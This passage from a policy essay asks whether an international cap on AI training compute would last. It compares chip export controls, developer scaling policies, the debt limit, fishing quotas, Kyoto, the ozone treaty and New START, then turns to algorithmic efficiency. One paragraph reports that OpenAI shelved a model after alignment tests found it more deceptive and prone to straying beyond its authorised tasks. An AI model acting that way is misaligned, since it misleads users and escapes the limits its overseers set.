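By 2006 the MTOPS formula was overstating some computers' usefulness for science by up to a factor of two, because it counted short, simple operations that makers had added to cheap chips for sound and video. It also rated a cluster of ordinary chips much like a specialised vector supercomputer, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once and was more useful for weapons research.

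The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. It is measured in weighted teraflops, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) sets out the weights:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

where V is the peak speed of a system's vector processors and N that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations a second. Under the first limit of 0.75, a company could export a vector machine of about 0.8 teraflops without a licence, or an ordinary one of 2.5. The Bureau chose that level partly because Chinese clusters built from off-the-shelf parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Here there was direct evidence that the old limit had become pointless.

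Because the two units counted different things, there was no fixed conversion between them, and it was hard to tell how much of the change came from better measurement and how much from a higher limit. Similarly, if the rules for a compute cap changed how low-precision arithmetic was counted, the largest permitted model could grow while the figure stayed at 10^27.

After that the limit rose more slowly, about 93-fold in 17 years. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent Congress a justification for one increase in February 2011, and its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit from 8.0 to 12.5. The reason for the 2023 increase was similar to that in 2002. New chips were about to push 32-processor servers over the limit, and banks, hospitals and other customers wanted these servers. According to the Bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement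 Decisions* (2023), the new limit left room for a few years' growth before the next adjustment. The Bureau expected no change in the number of licence applications.

By then everyone involved expected the limit to rise as faster computers became widely available. That made sense for an export control meant to keep rivals behind the best American machines, because the size of the gap mattered more than any particular speed. A compute cap, however, rests on the belief that models above a certain size are dangerous in themselves. Cheaper chips would let more people train such models, which would make the cap harder to enforce but the models no safer. Governments that raised the cap merely because more developers could reach it would be applying the reasoning behind export controls to a different problem.

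### AI chips for China

In October 2022 the United States added a separate limit for AI chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the reason was that advanced chips could help China modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and abuse human rights. The government has since tightened the limit, relaxed it and tightened it again.

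The first version of the US export controls on chips covered those that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had the H100's processing power but a slower connection. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the criteria so that they covered the H800 too. The new measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

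Naval designers had done the same with 10,000-ton cruisers, but the Bureau could close the gap within a year because it needed nobody's agreement to change its own rule. In early 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicted that Washington would extend the ban to chips below the threshold. Washington halted sales of the H20 that April, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

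The next relaxation was much larger. After a summit with President Xi in 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his government began to consider applications individually. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, which the 2022 rule had barred, and more memory. By that rule's measure, it is more than six times as powerful as the H20. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government also charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three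 people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

The ban was still working when Washington relaxed it, though it arguably mattered less because Nvidia had newer and better chips than the H200 by then. Chinese customers bought $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended in October 2026, which they would hardly have done if they could have got enough equally good ones at home. Washington relaxed the ban because it was costing an American company sales and hindering a deal with Beijing.

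China then imposed a limit of its own. It wanted its companies to depend less on American technology, so it withheld permission for large chip imports even though the companies were short of computing power. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s, with nearly as much computing power in total as the New Carlisle data centre, were in Hong Kong pending approval. Several large internet companies had received only around 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

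The United States tightened its rules again in the same week. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China, so a limit on shipments did not necessarily limit what they could use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force from 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also requires licences for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round the existing limits.

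The chip record is thus less one-sided than the computer record. A limit can get stricter as technology advances if the government still wants what the limit achieves. But American chip controls mostly hold back another country, and Nvidia, which loses sales because of them, has still spent years trying to loosen them. A compute cap would also hold back American developers, so it would have more opponents at home.

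### Caps that never took effect

The United States also came close to limiting how much AI computing power most of the world could buy. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Under the framework, eighteen close partners could buy American AI chips freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy effectively none. All other countries faced caps on the total processing performance they could import. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country up to 2027, although data-centre operators that met American security conditions could exceed it.

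These caps limited a country's stock of chips rather than the size of any training run, and most buyers would not have had to change their plans when they took effect. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline. That May, it agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the rule's basic allowance permitted over three years. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes the change as a move from restricting American technology to promoting it, in the hope that other countries would build on American chips before China could offer an alternative.

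No country had reached its cap, so the objections were about problems people expected, not experience showing that the caps were pointless or too expensive. Rhodium Group had warned that the rule split the European Union's single market by putting some members in the first group and others in the second, and that its fixed quantities could soon be obsolete. Partners resented their rank, much as Japan had resented its ratio. But the decision also depended on a new president with a different idea of how to stay ahead of China.

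The episode weakens the case for high caps a little. Supporters hope that a limit far above current use will survive long enough for people to get used to it. This one lasted less than four months, although few importers had come near it. A treaty would be harder to drop than a regulation that one government issued in its final week, but a new government could still leave the treaty before the cap had constrained anyone.

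### Promises by AI developers

In 2023, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework*. Both tie safeguards to what a model can do. If tests show that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it at any time.

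Some earlier limits have held. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than before, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level of danger at which its policy required them. Two months later OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent. In both cases the company's policy required extra work before a product's release, and the company did most of it.

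Anthropic did make that work easier. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that store the model, but was otherwise unchanged. The timing suggests that Anthropic dropped this requirement because it was hard to meet, since a malicious employee could steal a model as easily as before.

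In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of its policy separated measures it would take regardless of what competitors did from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic said that some of the stricter measures, such as protecting models from the most capable government hackers, were probably beyond any single company, and that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. According to the magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay its work if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant.

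OpenAI had already prepared for a similar situation in the April 2025 version of its framework, where it reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, and would adjust only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is an escalator clause for one company, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether its conditions were met, whereas the naval clause required the parties to consult for three months.

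Both companies were using the foreign availability argument that American officials had used about computers, which holds that restraint achieves nothing if others will supply the dangerous technology anyway. The argument has some force for a single company, because its limit can hurt the company while doing almost nothing for the world. An international cap is meant to remove the argument by restraining everyone at once, and the joint limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026 would do the same. Restraint would therefore probably be easier among parties that could check on one another than the companies' record suggests. If they could not check, a party that suspected another of a secret training run could make the same argument again.

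In 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

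OpenAI made a significant sacrifice by keeping this limit while it faced strong competitors. But it also had commercial reasons to keep it, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them or strays from its task. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI had already trained the model, could keep studying it, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A developer that reaches a compute cap can make better use of the compute it is allowed or ask its government to raise the cap. It cannot train the next larger model, however well that model might behave, whereas a developer that fails an alignment test can try to fix the model and test again.

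## Why were some numerical ceilings in other fields raised while others held?

Governments have also set numerical limits in fields other than warships and computers, and some of those limits have lasted. Congress has raised or suspended the limit on American federal debt whenever the Treasury was about to run out of room to borrow. European fisheries ministers often set quotas above what scientists advise, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when its emissions were far over its target. By contrast, the members of the ozone treaty have repeatedly made their limits stricter, and the United States and Russia kept at least roughly to their limits on nuclear warheads until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

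This section covers only five cases, chosen because they are well known. A limit usually becomes well known by failing publicly or succeeding unexpectedly, and few people write about one that has held for decades without dispute. The cases help explain how a ceiling gives way or survives, but they can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

| Ceiling | Number | Who could change it | When it bound | What happened |
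|---|---|---|---|---|
| US debt limit | $41.1 trillion since July 2025 | Congress, by ordinary law | Repeatedly, after Congress had voted the spending | Congress raised or suspended it every time |
| EU fishing quotas | A yearly tonnage for each stock | National ministers, jointly | Every year | Ministers set many above the advice, by shrinking margins |
| Canada's Kyoto target | 6% below 1990 emissions | The parties, with Canada's consent | 2008 to 2012 | Canada withdrew |
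| Montreal Protocol | Half of 1986 CFC use by 1998, later zero | Two-thirds of the parties | From 1989 | The parties tightened it |
| New START | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Both countries together | From 2018 | It roughly held, then expired |

### The American debt limit

The US debt limit caps the total amount the Treasury may owe. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Debt Limit*, Congress has acted 78 times since 1960 to raise the limit, extend it temporarily or redefine it. That count dates from the years after the 2008 financial crisis, so the total is now higher. The Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2023) lists 62 measures between 1978 and June 2023, or about one every nine months.

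Congress sometimes suspends the federal debt limit without setting a new figure. One such suspension ended in January 2025, and the limit came back at $36.1 trillion, exactly what the government owed that day, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025) explains. With no room to borrow more, the Treasury kept paying its bills through "extraordinary measures", such as delaying payments into retirement funds. In May the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that the money would probably run out in August, and in July Congress raised the limit by $5 trillion, according to Brookings' *What is the federal debt ceiling?* (2017, since updated).

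The government soon used most of the new headroom. On 1 December 2026, Pringle (2026), in *Congress now has 10 days to avoid the fourth shutdown*, put the debt at $40.62 trillion, rising by about $8 billion a day. The government had used about 90% of the extra $5 trillion in 17 months, and at that pace the rest would last another 60 days. Rainey (2026), in *US Will Hit Debt Limit Again in Early 2027*, reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, expects the Treasury to reach the limit slightly later, in February or March 2027, and to exhaust its extraordinary measures around October.

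Congress keeps raising the debt limit because the limit is reached only after Congress has approved the taxes and spending that create the debt. By then the government already owes the money, so refusing an increase would mean failing to pay bondholders, pensioners or suppliers. The Treasury warns that this would cause another financial crisis, and no Congress has been willing to risk one.

Defenders of the debt limit can argue that its deadline at least forces lawmakers to talk about borrowing. In 2011, a standoff over the limit led to a law that capped part of federal spending for ten years. But Congress later raised those caps too, in a series of deals, and the Bipartisan Policy Center points out that the standoffs have led to higher interest rates and credit downgrades.

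A compute cap could end up in a similar position if a government let companies build and borrow for larger training runs and then told them to stop. The consequences would be milder, because the companies could use the chips to serve customers, while a government that cannot borrow has few other ways to pay its debts on time.

### Fishing quotas above the scientific advice

Every December, the fisheries ministers of the European Union agree how many tonnes of each commercial fish stock their fleets may catch the following year. Scientists, mostly working through the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, first recommend a maximum for most stocks, but the ministers don't have to follow it. *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* compared the quotas with the scientific advice from 2001 to 2019 and found that ministers had set about six in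 ten above it. Over those years the average excess fell from 39% to 10% of the advised catch.

The ministers have reasons to exceed the limit. Their fishermen already own boats and owe money on them, so a lower quota hurts them immediately. The benefit of leaving more fish in the sea comes later and is shared with fleets from other countries. Ministers who want higher quotas for different stocks can also support each other.

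In 2013 the EU reformed its fisheries law to stop this. The ministers had to reach sustainable fishing rates "by 2015 where possible" and by 2020 at the latest for all stocks, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice* (2020). The standard was maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year.

EU fisheries ministers missed the deadline. On 17 December 2020 they set about a third of the 2021 Atlantic quotas that the EU manages alone above the advised level, according to FishSec's *Fisheries ministers continue overfishing in breach of EU law* (2020). ClientEarth's *Taking stock 2024* found that the 2024 quotas were better overall than those for 2020 to 2023, but that progress since 2015 had been far too slow. The missed deadline is a matter of fact, but both groups campaign for lower quotas, so their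 judgement of what counts as slow is open to argument.

A third is still well below six in ten, though the two figures cover different sets of stocks. The 2013 law's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because the average excess was already shrinking before the reform and some advice may have become easier to accept as stocks recovered. The deadline probably helped a little by giving campaigners and officials a legal standard to judge each new set of quotas against.

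Governments might set a compute cap the same way, with an expert panel recommending a number and ministers deciding. The fishing record suggests that ministers would often set the cap higher than the panel recommended. But because fisheries scientists published their advice separately, anyone could measure how far the quotas exceeded it.

### Canada leaves the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, required Canada to keep its average greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. Canada's emissions were already well above the 1990 level in 1997, and they kept rising as Alberta produced more oil. Canada ratified the treaty in 2002, although the United States, its largest trading partner, had rejected it the year before. A new government took office in 2006 and soon declared the target out of reach. In 2009, even after a recession, emissions were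 about 17% above the 1990 level, or roughly a quarter above the target.

On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, one year after formal notice and about two weeks before the five-year period for meeting the target ended. Canada had therefore left before anyone could formally find that it had missed its target.

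Canada could have complied by buying allowances from countries that were under their treaty targets. Kent put the cost at about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and he objected to sending that much money abroad for an agreement that did not bind the United States or China, the two largest emitters. AI companies have used much the same argument to loosen their own promises. It was stronger in Canada's case because the country produced only about 2% of the world's emissions.

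The treaty did require a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% as a penalty. But each country chose whether to accept a target for the next period, and Canada had already said that it would not. The penalty could therefore only hurt a government that intended to stay. Farrell and Maskin's kind of punishment has the same weakness when the offender no longer needs the agreement.

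Of the five cases, Kyoto most resembles a high cap in its timing. Governments agreed on the targets in 1997 but did not have to meet them until 2008, so they could leave the unpopular work of meeting them to their successors. Chayes and Chayes would expect officials to use such a delay to build the institutions that make compliance routine. The European Union did, and had a market for emission permits running by 2005. Canada published several plans, but none stopped its emissions from rising. Headroom gives governments a chance to prepare for a limit, but they may not take it, as Canada's case shows.

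### The ozone treaty and its substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Developing countries got about ten more years and money from a common fund to help them switch. In 2007 the parties also agreed to phase out HCFCs, less harmful chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, ten years earlier than planned.

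The parties could act this quickly because of an unusual procedure called adjustment. Panels of scientists and engineers regularly report on the ozone layer and the available substitutes. Any party can then propose a new schedule, at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Six months after official notification, the new schedule binds every party, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adjustment applies only to chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

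The procedure can also loosen the limits. In 2018 the parties used it to very slightly widen the permitted uses of the last HCFCs, for instance in servicing old fire-fighting equipment. But nearly every adjustment has tightened the schedule, and no country has left the treaty.

Substitutes seem to be the main reason the limits on CFCs held. The limits helped to create substitutes, which then made stricter limits acceptable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed limits for years. It cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Once a company had paid for factories to make the replacements, it gained from an early end to CFCs, because its customers would then have to buy the replacements.

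The treaty's exemptions support this explanation. Parties can allow continued production for an "essential use" if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no feasible alternative exists. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years under this exemption. The exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil, were much larger. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but American growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes argued that nothing else worked as well. For that year the parties allowed the United States more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The countries, treaty and voting rule were the same as for CFCs, but the parties still relaxed the limit where the substitute was poor. As growers found alternatives, the parties approved smaller exemptions each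 time, until little was left.

A country that left the treaty would also have lost most of its suppliers and customers for the controlled chemicals, because the treaty bars its members from trading them with countries outside it.

Scientists found one serious case of cheating on the Montreal Protocol. Members reported almost no production of CFC-11 after 2010, but in 2018 researchers who monitor the atmosphere found that emissions had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. A secret training run would leave no comparable trace in the air and would be over in weeks, while the CFC-11 violation took several years to detect.

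### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or 800 including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to prevent a breakout, in which a country puts a large reserve of launchers into service at short notice. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

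The United States and Russia both met New START's limits on nuclear weapons by the February 2018 deadline, and neither asked to raise them. The treaty ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents agreed to in 2021. In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the limits.

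Russia's last declaration under New START, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). The State Department later judged that Russia did not exceed the treaty's limits by a large amount in 2024, but that it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year.

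In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his administration had not formally replied when the treaty ended, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The administration later rejected the offer. The offer left out inspections, data exchanges and some new Russian strategic weapons that the treaty did not cover. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, thinks Putin mainly wanted to save money for the war in Ukraine.

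The American case for letting New START expire was partly about Russia's conduct. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision and quotes American officials who held that Russia had flouted the terms for years, so the United States would in effect have been binding only itself. The officials also thought the limits no longer matched the threat, because the treaty covered neither Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons nor China, whose arsenal roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025 by the estimate Messmer cites.

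Since February 2026 the two governments have behaved differently. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promised to respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, and Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has probably stayed below them. Their own estimate of 1,596 warheads, with 892 on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, is slightly over the limit, but such estimates are too rough to prove a breach. Without data exchanges or inspections, outsiders can no longer tell a small violation from a counting error.

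The United States has made no such promise and has prepared to expand. Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty, with work to start after 1 March 2026. In July a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing the number of warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored ones and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reported his remarks for Russian state media). Kristensen and colleagues list the United States among the countries that have decided to enlarge their arsenals. But in late October Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, was still arguing that the administration would be right to add warheads to its missiles, which suggests that it had not yet done so in significant numbers.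 *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) put the number of warheads on American ballistic missiles at about 1,370 when the treaty expired.

The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticised the lack of negotiations on a replacement, which had still not begun by December.

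Both countries could go well past the old limits with weapons they already own. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads each could add.

| Where | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds | days or weeks |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | months |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 | up to several years |

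These numbers help explain why the end of the treaty did not start an immediate race. In terms of the earlier game, the one-time gain from a breakout was small except with bombers, and the other side was likely to notice and respond in time. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia might load warheads faster if the Americans began. Both countries had also planned their new missiles on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits, so a larger force would take money and workers from programmes that were already late. A government with a large stock of chips could do much more in the first six weeks of a breakout.

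### How often states leave, and what inspectors see

Counts across many treaties help guard against reading too much into famous cases. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer found just over 1,500 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 from some 5,400 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. That is fewer than one withdrawal for every three treaties over six decades, even though most of the treaties had several members and many had dozens. Some withdrawals were only administrative, as when a country left an old labour convention because it had joined the new version.

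Canada's exit was therefore unusual, but Helfer's figure offers limited reassurance about a compute cap. By Downs and colleagues' argument, most treaties require little of their members, so few members have a reason to leave. Helfer's count also omits limits that end in other ways. It would exclude New START, because nobody withdrew, and any treaty whose members stayed but kept raising the limit or ignored it.

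Arms control has a more discouraging record. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties oversee them. Some agreements give an independent body the right to check compliance. In others, states report on themselves or only consult one another when one has a concern. Nearly 40% have no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

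Wan and colleagues produced these findings at a two-day research event in April 2026. The findings mostly concern how governments set up agreements, and don't compare how long verified and unverified ones lasted. The group believes that agreements without enforcement are the most fragile, which is plausible, but a party that has lost interest in a limit can leave it however good the inspections are. The INF Treaty on medium-range missiles had thorough inspections in its early years and still collapsed in 2019. Messmer describes two decades in which the United States and Russia ignored, suspended, left or violated many of their arms treaties.

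Wan and colleagues suggest that adversaries build lasting verification when each has a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. Governments that feared a rival's secret training run would fit that description, but they would also have to agree that such runs were worth preventing at home.

### What the limits that held had in common

How easily a limit could be verified made surprisingly little difference to whether governments lawfully loosened it. No limit in the table is easier to verify than the US debt limit, because the Treasury publishes the national debt every working day, yet it has been raised more often than any of the others. The European quotas and Canada's emission figures were also public. Verification cannot stop the parties from changing a limit they no longer like. It matters when a party would like to cheat in secret, as the Chinese CFC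 producers did, or will hold back only if it can see its rival doing the same.

The ceilings differed in who could change them. Congress votes on both the spending and the limit, and fisheries ministers answer to fleets that want more fish, so in both cases the decision-makers are under direct pressure to raise the limit. Under the ozone treaty, a majority could impose stricter limits on a reluctant minority, and trade rules discouraged the minority from leaving. Majority voting worked less well for cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues describe how a group of states used it to avoid vetoes and ban the weapons. The ban attracted 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A compute cap would be of little use without the countries that have the most chips, and they are unlikely to join if others can outvote them.

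New START's limits ended on a fixed date unless the two governments acted to keep them. Limits that continued by default would have been more durable, at least against the kind of neglect Washington showed toward Putin's offer, although either country could still have withdrawn.

Timing also mattered. The debt limit and the fishing quotas apply to people who have already spent the money or bought the boats, so a strict limit causes them an immediate loss. The chemical companies invested in substitutes after they knew that limits were coming, and those investments gave them a reason to support the treaty. A high compute cap would have an advantage because governments would announce it before companies had built for larger runs. But if companies expected governments to raise the cap, as Congress raises the debt limit, they would build for larger runs anyway and could later cite the finished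 data centres as a reason to raise it.

The comparison with the ozone treaty is weakest on substitutes. A new refrigerant kept food cold without destroying the ozone layer. A developer under a compute cap could look for methods that get more capability from each FLOP, but the model might be just as dangerous as the larger one the cap was meant to prevent. Companies would then find it easier to comply with the cap, but the cap would prevent less harm.

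The limits that lasted were also easier to keep because few governments badly wanted to exceed them. By the time CFC limits became strict, industry had substitutes to sell. For most of the time New START was in force, neither the United States nor Russia thought it would gain anything from a few hundred more warheads. American interest in a larger arsenal grew when China, which had never accepted the limits, began expanding its own. In AI, the desire to use more training compute is already strong, and investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. Even two governments that were content with a compute cap could come to regret it if a third country outside the agreement began training models of the same size.

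## Could a cap lose its effect without being raised or renounced?

A compute cap could lose its effect while the limit stayed at 10^27 FLOP and no party asked to raise it or gave notice to leave. Governments would adopt the cap because they feared what very large models could do, but it would limit only the computation used to train them. Developers can learn to build an equally capable model with less computation, or do more of the work in ways the agreement doesn't count. Someone could also train a prohibited model in a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

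### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. They redesign the network, adjust the training procedure or choose better text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual name for this, algorithmic progress, a bit of a misnomer, because better data contributes too. Effective compute expresses these gains in the same unit as the cap. It is the number of FLOP that an older method would have needed for the same result:

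E = C × g^t

where C is the compute really used, g the yearly gain in efficiency and t the number of years since a reference date.

Suppose g is 3 and the parties sign a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Three years later, a developer who trains up to the cap gets a result that would have taken 27 times as much compute (3 × 3 × 3) at signing, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. To keep effective compute where it was, the parties would have to divide the cap by 27, to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

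Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI later combined a general scale of model ability with estimates of training compute and put the gain at about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, also found a rate higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The highest estimates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included training after pretraining.

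| Yearly gain | What a 10^27 run is worth after three years, at the old efficiency | Cap that would hold effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 4.1 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^32 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could perform 4.6 × 10^21 operations in under five months, so one chip would match the largest run permitted three years earlier. MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, which helps explain the number. In a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.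 Almost any model that follows an inefficient one looks like a large gain in efficiency. The reader expected the estimate to be close to earlier ones if those two models were left out.

How capable a model can become under the cap depends on how fast the best developers improve their methods, and the estimates of three to six seem the better guide to that rate. Other developers could well catch up faster than that, since they can copy published methods and train on the leader's output. Their rate determines how soon a much smaller project can build a similar model, and it is closer to what MIRI measured.

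The most recent evidence points to faster progress but is hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, in this case OpenAI's own code. It has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Both bigger runs and better methods lower the loss, however, so these figures alone do not give a value for g. Progress on broad tests of ability also did not speed up as much, as 凤凰网 notes in its account of the analysis.

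### A number that should fall

Once developers reached the cap, they would ask for a higher one, while anyone who still believed in its purpose would have to ask for a lower one, which would be much harder to get. A cap of 3.7 × 10^25 would have prohibited both Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, so companies would have to stop making models of a size they already sell. The lowered cap would be the kind of limit that supporters of the high cap set out to avoid.

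Companies don't always want higher compute figures in AI rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the compute threshold in safety rules for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, 凤凰网 reports. But a company gives up far less by supporting a lower threshold of that kind than by supporting a lower cap.

A high cap might miss many of the models it was meant to stop. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If governments had agreed in early 2025 on a cap of 10^27, expecting it to stop models far beyond those of the day, Anthropic would still have built some of the strongest models in the world with less than a tenth of the allowance. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, which makes total training compute a poor guide to what a model can do.

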